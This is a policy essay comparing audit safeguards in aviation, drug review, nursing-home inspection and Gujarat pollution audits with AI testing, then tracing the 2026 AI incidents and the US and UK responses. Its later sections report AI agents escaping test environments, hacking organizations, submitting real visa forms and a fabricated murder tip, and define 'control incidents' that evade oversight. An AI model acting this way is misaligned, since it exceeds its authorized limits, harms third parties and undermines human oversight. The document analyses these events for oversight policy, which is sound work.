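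These changes address several of the problems the reviewers found. Their effect on safety will be hard to measure because fatal airliner crashes were already rare, at about one per 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide.

The delegation that made the news in 2026 concerned a later step, the airworthiness certificate that each finished plane needs before Boeing can deliver it, even when the FAA has already approved the design. The FAA took over issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue them in alternate weeks. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that, after months of review, the agency decided Boeing's final checks were good enough because the company's staff and government inspectors were making similar findings. Boeing regained the authority for all 737 MAX and 787 planes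 on 20 July 2026, according to *US FAA to allow Boeing self certify ALL of its B737 MAX* (Corry, 2026).

Having Boeing and the FAA check planes in alternate weeks was a sensible way to compare a company with its regulator, and AI testers could copy it. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was watching the results. The two also checked different planes, so they could have missed the same kinds of defect at the same rate.

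Final checks by government inspectors do not guarantee safety. The FAA had been issuing the 737 MAX's airworthiness certificates itself for about four years when a panel flew off a nearly new Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024. The agency says that returning the final checks to Boeing will free FAA inspectors to look for defects earlier in production, where they might do more good.

### What deadlines did to drug reviews

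By the early 1990s the FDA, the US drug regulator, was slow to complete the safety reviews introduced by the 1938 drug law, and patients and companies wanted quicker decisions. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund the FDA's reviewers, and the agency accepts targets for how quickly it decides.

The target for a standard review was 10 months after Congress revised the law in 1997, and 6 months for drugs with priority, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The FDA promised to meet these targets for 90 percent of new drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports. (A drug can take longer than the target because the FDA's decision may be to ask for more evidence.)

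Critics had warned that the fees would make the FDA too dependent on the companies whose products it judged. Daniel Carpenter, who also helped write the standard for proving capture, worked with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn on the narrower question of whether deadlines led to unsafe approvals. Their data covered every new type of drug the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, so they could compare the timing of approvals before and after the deadlines were introduced.

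In a study published in March 2008, 14 percent of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had safety problems, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. The obvious interpretation is that reviewers with little time left approved drugs they would otherwise have questioned further.

The FDA disputed the data. Carpenter conceded that the study had left out four or five "black box" warnings, the most serious a drug label can carry, but said the FDA's own figures had missed many more. He released his raw data and a 151-page memo. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that the rate for the comparison group of 226 drugs was 5 percent in the revised analysis. Drugs approved just before a deadline still did worse. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had not yet had a chance to review the new figures.

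The correction shows how few cases the result depends on. In a group of 226 drugs, the difference between 3 and 5 percent is four or five drugs:

226 × (0.05 − 0.03) ≈ 4.5.

Another possible explanation for the pattern is that reviewers finish easy cases early and take until the deadline over difficult ones, which would be more likely to cause problems later whatever the deadline was. The data from before 1992 help address this possibility, but nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random.

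The study does not show that industry funding is harmful in itself. The fees paid for more reviewers, which should have improved reviews, but the law that introduced the fees also introduced the deadlines. Carpenter and his colleagues wanted to keep the benefit and reduce the risk by "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", as Psychiatric Times quotes them. But the agency negotiates its targets with the industry that pays the fees, so money could still influence how much time reviewers get.

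AI testers face a harder deadline than the FDA does. A drug company cannot sell a drug until the FDA approves it, even if the FDA misses its target date, but an AI company can launch a model when the AI Security Institute still needs another week to test it.

### Whether trust improved nursing homes

John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai tested whether managers who feel trusted cooperate more or take advantage. They studied Australian nursing homes in the late 1980s, using government inspections of 410 homes and interviews with their directors. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite 1994) reports that homes whose managers felt inspectors had trusted them later complied better with standards of care.

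This is the most direct test of rapport in any of the fields considered here, and its result supports rapport. But inspectors intervened more in homes that seemed untrustworthy and likely to slip into poor care, so the managers they trusted may have been the ones who were going to improve anyway. The study only observed how trusting inspectors chose to be and did not assign them at random to be more or less trusting.

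A companion study is more useful for AI, because it separates being friendly from being lenient. Braithwaite had developed the idea of "reintegrative shaming", which means telling people plainly that they have done wrong while still treating them with respect and accepting them back once they put it right. The opposite is stigmatising them, or treating them as bad people. Braithwaite (1994), in *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards*, compared homes according to the attitude of the inspectors who visited:

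| Inspectors' attitude | What happened to compliance afterwards |
|---|---|
| Disapproving but respectful | Improved significantly |
| Tolerant and understanding | Came between the other two |
| Stigmatising | Fell |

Respectful criticism worked only when the nursing home and the inspectors depended on each other in some way. This supports the advocates of rapport, since criticism seems to count for more when it comes from someone the manager has to keep dealing with. But inspectors who were merely understanding got worse results than those who said what was wrong, which supports the people who worry about rapport.

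Braithwaite and Makkai also asked whether fear of punishment explained compliance. In *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, 410 heads of small organisations were somewhat more likely to comply if they thought inspectors would detect a breach, but it made no difference how likely or severe they thought punishment would be. *Dialectics of Corporate Deterrence* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1994) found similar partial support for the idea that expecting detection encourages compliance, among nursing homes in large cities in four Australian states.

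These studies seem to use largely the same homes, so they do not independently confirm one another. Because the available sanctions covered a narrow range, the finding on punishment is weak evidence of what a very large fine would do. The inspectors, like Bardach and Kagan's, also had legal powers, so the results are little help in judging what a testing body without such powers could achieve through trust.

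### How Gujarat's factories bought clean reports

The best evidence on independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, whose pollution regulator oversees about 20,000 plants. Since 1996 a court order had required many of the dirtier ones to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times and measure pollution in the plant's air and water. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

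Officials, auditors and factory managers all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Some audits cost less than taking the required measurements would have, so the auditors had presumably skipped some. Yet the rules looked strict. An audit firm could check the same plant for at most three years in a row, and its teams had to qualify again every two years. The regulator could strike off a firm for false reporting and close a plant that broke the rules.

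Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test new rules in two industrial regions. The study covered all 473 eligible plants, most of them textile factories, and randomly assigned about half to the new rules for two years.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
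| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees ($480) | A common pool, 45,000 rupees ($900) on average |
| Repeat checks | None that auditors expected | Unannounced checks on a random 20 percent of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

Technical staff from engineering colleges did the repeat checks, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Their colleges were not allowed to audit these plants, so they had no business to lose by finding a wrong reading. Near the end of the experiment, the staff made the same checks at some plants under the old rules, where auditors did not expect repeat checks.

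Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a harmful form of air pollution, but the repeat checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would not attract attention.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 28.8 percent of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced this by 23.4 percentage points:

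28.8 − 23.4 = 5.4 percent.

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about four-fifths. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules, so it is unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread.) The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, so the reduction is much less certain than the improvement in honesty. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

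The proportion of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator used its toughest penalties mainly on them. Plants slightly over the limit risked little if an auditor reported their pollution honestly. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity or water in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

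The experiment tested all the changes together, so it does not show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to earn more for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the other parts would have worked alone. For example, auditors still gain from being lenient if the plant can rehire them, and higher pay without checks would give them no reason to be more accurate. They estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though they describe these figures as tentative. Two years may also have been too short for plants and auditors to learn how to get around the new rules, perhaps by bribing the checkers.

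### Which safeguards could carry over to AI testing

The evidence for the safeguards in these four fields varies a lot in strength, so the table shows the evidence for each safeguard alongside a possible equivalent for AI.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it works | Equivalent in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody other than the company assigns the auditor | Strong, as part of the Gujarat package | A government assigns private evaluators to developers from an approved list |
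| A common pool pays a fixed fee | Strong, as part of the same package | Developers pay a levy, and evaluators get the same fee whatever they find |
| Unannounced repeat checks | Strong, as part of the same package | A second team repeats a random sample of tests on a saved copy of the model |
| Pay for accuracy | Moderate, from the change in the second year | A bonus for serious weaknesses that another team can reproduce |
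| Frank criticism within a respectful relationship | Moderate, from nursing homes | Regular contact, with a written list of weaknesses the developer has not fixed |
| More staff and less pressure from deadlines | Weak and disputed, from medicines | A minimum testing period, which restarts if the developer changes the model substantially |
| Officials keep control of new safety-critical features | Expert judgement after the 737 MAX crashes | A government body does its own tests for new dangerous abilities |
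| Company engineers can speak directly to officials | Expert judgement after the 737 MAX crashes | A developer's safety staff can contact testers without asking a manager |

The reforms from Gujarat would matter most for private evaluators whom developers choose and pay. The AI Security Institute, whose staff the government pays, needs them less but could still use repeat checks. Repeat checks would be easier in some ways than in Gujarat, because a factory's pollution changes from day to day while a saved copy of a model stays the same.

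Accuracy is harder to reward in AI testing than in pollution auditing. The checkers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants with the same equipment, so disagreement usually meant that somebody was wrong. If one AI evaluator finds a way round a model's safeguards and another does not, the first may just be more skilled. A bonus for agreeing with the other team would punish the better tester. Evaluators should instead earn the bonus for finding weaknesses that the other team can reproduce once it has seen how the attack works.

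Random assignment would also work less well with few qualified evaluators and few developers, because an evaluator might expect to be assigned to the same company again soon, or hope for a job there. Learning how a developer's systems work takes time, so changing evaluators every year could waste much of the testing period. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has a lot to learn about each client. An AI evaluator could stay with a developer for two or three years, as long as the developer had no say in choosing the next one.

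As a cheaper first step, governments could require AI developers to tell testers about every significant change up to launch and to describe the whole system in one document. Boeing expanded what MCAS could do on the 737 MAX after it had described the system to the FAA. Similarly, AI developers often change a model or its safeguards after testers have seen them, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

Independent evaluators would also need someone with the power to act on their reports, because honest audits in Gujarat made a clear difference only at plants that could expect a serious penalty.

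## What the AI incidents of 2026 brought about

When AI developers began reporting their own serious failures in the summer of 2026, the American and British governments had few powers over them similar to those Gujarat's regulator had over factories. If public pressure drives oversight, the failures should have led to more such powers, because there were many of them and they stayed in the news for months.

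### What the companies disclosed

In July OpenAI reported that one of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organizations during testing (PBS, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*), and by 10 September it had revealed a fourth case. In mid-September OpenAI described six more incidents and a new framework for reporting them (Wheatley, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, 2026). The AI Security Institute had a similar failure in its July tests.

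These incidents only partly fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. They were sudden and suggested that greater harm was possible, but officials and the public did not learn of them at the same time. The developers usually knew first, and they could choose when to publish and how to describe what had happened.

Reporting laws did little to inform the public about the incidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, points out that the public learned of them from independent researchers, the developers themselves, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators. California already required developers to report some incidents, but state officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

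### The testing framework that was already due

The first official response seemed to come within days. On 3 August a White House official said the administration had finalised voluntary tests of how well the most advanced American models can hack. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, noted how soon this followed the two companies' disclosures.

However, President Trump had ordered the tests on 2 June, in the executive order that also set up voluntary previews of new models. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that officials finished the framework by the order's deadline. The framework would probably have appeared in early August even if no agent had escaped.

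The incidents may still have affected the framework's content. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the tests at the White House the week before, and Anthropic had been invited to a meeting there on 4 August. But the official would not explain what the government would measure or how it would report results, and the White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News. It may well still be secret. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a post on a software company's blog and not a strong source, describes officials discussing the tests in November but does not mention a published text. The June order had already made much of the process classified, so the secrecy is not a reaction to the incidents.

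Other American measures also came too early to have been caused by the incidents. By 15 July the White House had announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about security flaws, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The year's most forceful measure, export controls on two Anthropic models, dates from 12 June. The Miami Herald reported that the Commerce Department used powers from a 2018 law in a way it had not before. A person close to Anthropic told the paper that the government had approved one of the models, Fable 5, for release.

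Claude Mythos, in April, mainly alarmed officials and security experts, so it is weak evidence that public pressure drove policy, even if it could be seen as the year's focusing event. The export controls do not look like a concession to voters either.

### The accord of 29 September

The evidence that the incidents had an effect is stronger for the White House accord. The incidents had continued for two months, and developers, especially Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were calling for a slower pace. On 22 September, Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had refused to let the government shield AI companies from liability. A week later, six chief executives signed the accord at the White House.

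According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give the staff who oversee the models enough authority to stop them from hacking. They also agreed to outside assessments and to have a committee of independent board members review reports on their controls. The passage on hacking suggests that the incidents shaped the commitments, because the companies' 2023 pledges had concentrated on testing models before release.

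Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. He praised the companies' "self-policing" and listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball notes that he omitted the FTC. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start".

Also that day, opponents blocked the AI safety-review bill in the Senate, and the New York Times reported, based on internal emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face breach. The Goldman Sachs emails revealed the same kind of fact in 2010, but this time the opposition did not collapse.

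### Twenty visa applications

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, federal personnel chief Scott Kupor and Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael. Its job included putting the accord into practice. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton might let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards.

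The task force had its first case within a week. During a test, Anthropic had given a model a practice copy of an American visa form to fill in. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It sent one application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete. The department processed none of them, and an official there said its systems had not been compromised.

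Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. It also had to tell the Philadelphia police about a different case. On 18 July, according to the Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page collected tips about unsolved murders, and the model submitted an invented tip, posing as somebody who might know about a killing.

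*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the task force's full response of 9 October. The task force's leaders described the events as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and said they expected Anthropic to be open with the public and everyone affected, and to repair any harm. They also said that every AI company must disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with law enforcement, repair the damage and introduce safeguards, and that this "notification and remediation process is not optional".

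The administration had not spoken to AI companies like this before, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the statement as a rare effort to exert more power over them. But the statement cites no law, and it does not define an incident, set a deadline in hours or days, name an agency to check compliance, or specify a penalty. The only agreement it mentions is a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, apparently the accord. If so, the task force was treating a voluntary promise by six companies as an obligation on all of them.

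At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force took milder steps, asking the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk and putting Michael in charge of designing a way for developers to report incidents. It discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

On 16 October NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency published practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The practices were voluntary, although the task force had called reporting compulsory a week earlier. They are still probably the most useful result of the episode, because they define what companies should report. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that get past its operator's limits or human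 oversight, even if this affects nobody outside the company. The agencies also ask for reports of near misses, and for logs that nobody can alter undetected. Judging by Hoefer's account, the visa applications would qualify as a control incident.

### Whether it paid to report

Anthropic reported the visa applications about two weeks after finding them, and the task force publicly rebuked the company the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the Philadelphia police also complained that Anthropic had taken two months to tell them.

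Most of that delay was in noticing the problem. The false tip went in on 18 July, Anthropic detected it about ten weeks later, and the police heard within another week or two. The task force warned companies against "delayed notification", but a company that rarely checks what its agents have done can report everything it finds immediately and still leave the public uninformed. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks made this point about Britain's plans in Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). An OpenAI agent had got into Australia's Medicare portal, and months passed before anyone detected and disclosed the intrusion. Baker concluded that a reporting rule would have little effect unless companies also monitored their agents while they ran.

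Anthropic was not fined and lost no product over the rebuke, but disclosure had already caused other trouble for both Anthropic and OpenAI. In a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress complained that Anthropic had not said whether anyone had noticed odd network traffic before 23 July. They also pointed to OpenAI's full technical report of 26 August and its decision to hold back a large training run, and asked whether Anthropic would do the same. OpenAI faced a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach.

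A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a developer finds an incident that nobody else knows about. Reporting it costs the company *R* in bad publicity, legal bills and official attention. If the company keeps quiet, there is a probability *q* that somebody finds out, which would cost it *H*. A company that cared only about cost would report the incident when

*q* × *H* > *R*, or *q* > *R*/*H*.

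If exposure would harm a company twice as much as coming forward, the company reports only when it puts the chance of exposure above 50 percent. That threshold falls to 10 percent if exposure would do ten times as much harm.

The statement of 9 October raised *R*, because other developers could see what happened to the one that came forward. It raised *H* only through an unspecified threat. The voluntary practices of 16 October would raise *q* where companies follow them, because accurate logs make incidents harder to conceal. A fixed penalty for hiding an incident, set well above anything a company suffers for reporting one, would have given companies a clearer reason to report.

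Later the administration tried to lower *R*. On 12 November the task force discussed how to get critical infrastructure providers to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). A memo of 7 December gives federal agencies 12 months to encourage companies to share cyber threat information and to propose ways to ease their liability when they do. Stan (2026) notes in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* that companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report.

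It is unclear whether the plan helps an AI developer whose own model did the hacking. Reuters described it as a plan for infrastructure providers, which are normally the victims. Emergent's post extends it to AI companies. The difference matters because Bessent objected in September to excusing AI companies for harm. The government could avoid that by preventing anyone from using the report against the company, while leaving the company liable for what its model did.

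Developers kept disclosing incidents through the summer, and Curi and colleagues noticed more such posts in the weeks before 9 October. Fear of exposure may explain some of them, since Hugging Face would almost certainly have noticed a break-in. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". It would have looked bad if a newspaper had found the visa applications a month later. It is unknown whether the October rebuke made other developers less willing to disclose incidents. Counting later disclosures would not settle the question, because fewer reports could also mean fewer incidents.

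### Britain's measures of 12 October

The incidents influenced Britain's announcement three days later more than they influenced the American testing framework. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government promised to work out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, because such an incident might spread faster than the emergencies it normally plans for. It also wanted to protect essential services from loss of control, where an AI system evades human oversight.

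The press release uses mostly tentative language. The government would "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and "look at" how to identify and report near misses. Muncaster's account of Narayan's speech is firmer and describes amendments to the bill. The bill predates the incidents, and under either account the changes would not give anyone power over a developer's unreleased model.

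The deaths of 1937 had also led to an addition to an existing bill, but that addition placed a new duty on drug manufacturers. Narayan only advised AI developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

### The subpoenas and the state lawsuits

The toughest action against developers after July relied on existing law. In mid-October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can ask a court to enforce a subpoena, so companies can't decline one as they can a voluntary test. The investigation began in the summer, so it was not a response to the visa applications, though the demand for testimony may have been.

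Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. Their complaints allege that ChatGPT harmed its users, especially children, in ways that include encouraging delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. Florida had brought a similar suit in June, before any of the hacking disclosures. These cases could lead to court orders and large payments, but they are evidence of pressure over chatbots rather than escaped agents.

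### What the responses oblige anyone to do

| Response in 2026 | What it requires of developers | Enforcement and penalty | Planned before the July disclosures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hacking tests, 3 August | Nothing; taking part is voluntary | None | Yes, ordered on 2 June |
| White House accord, 29 September | Internal controls, outside audits and a board committee, for six signatories | None announced | No sign of it |
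| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | Nothing by itself | No penalties announced | No sign of it |
| Reporting demand, 9 October | Immediate disclosure and repair of harm, for all AI companies | The task force; no penalty specified | No |
| Britain's measures, 12 October | Nothing yet | None yet | Partly; the bill already existed |
| US incident practices, 16 October | Nothing; the practices are voluntary | None | Undisclosed |
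| FTC inquiries | Documents and testimony from the companies it names | The FTC, through the courts | Unclear; they began that summer |
| State lawsuits against OpenAI | Whatever a court orders | The courts; damages or penalties | Florida sued in June |

### Whether voters were paying attention

Few polls about AI measure salience, which is what matters in Culpepper's theory. A survey that Anthropic published in October found that 39 percent of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but that finding does not show whether the prospect would change their vote. The data-centre survey that Culpepper cited has the same weakness.

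The midterm elections of 3 November are better evidence. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and AI was a newly prominent issue. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, described candidates of both parties campaigning on lost jobs, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that AI seemed to decide few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favoured safety rules did well. Because the election was so lopsided, it is hard to separate the effect of a candidate's position on AI from the effect of their party.

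The public did take notice of AI, but mostly because of concerns about jobs, bills and children. An agent that escapes from a test does the average voter no visible harm, so the terms of testing could still be set with little public attention.

Politicians can also respond to what they expect voters to care about. The accord, the task force and the reporting demand all came in the five weeks before the election. By the task force's meeting on 12 November, the discussion had turned to how to relieve companies of legal worries. An electoral motive would explain this pattern, but so would officials discovering that they needed companies to talk to them.

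### Speed, strength and durability

Incidents can produce a quick response. The accord came 61 days after Anthropic's first disclosure, and the reporting demand came within about a day of the company's call to the State Department. The American drug law of 1938 took about eight months from the first deaths. The White House responses of 2026 were fast partly because they changed very little. They needed only a signature, an announcement or a press statement, whereas Congress had to pass the 1938 law.

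Their weakness is the main evidence against the public-pressure view. Between July and early December, neither the United States nor Britain created a new legal duty for frontier developers to report incidents or submit models for testing. Biden's 2023 order had required developers to report their safety tests, though no comparable incident had prompted it. In 2026, after a string of incidents, the American government settled for less. The difference was the administration, and an incident may not be enough to move a president who opposes the remedy. Supporters of the view can fairly reply that nobody had died in these incidents, whereas the elixir killed more than a hundred people.

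As in the Facebook case, an incident seems to have more effect where officials already have powers to use. When the European Commission asked both companies for further details in November, it could back the request with possible fines.

It is too early to judge how long the American responses will last. The task force's 120-day window closes on 12 February 2027, and the accord will last as long as the president and six companies find it useful. Official attention has also begun to shift from what developers' models do on their own to what attackers do with AI. A letter of 17 November on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) urged the task force to launch a national effort against AI-enabled attacks, citing flaws in web software and unknown agents in bank accounts. It asked for better defensive tools and guidance, which developers would find much easier to support than a rule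 about their own tests.

If Downs was right about what survives an alarm, the reporting system that Michael is building and the agencies' definition of a control incident are the most likely to last. The new Congress can write both into law from January, with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.
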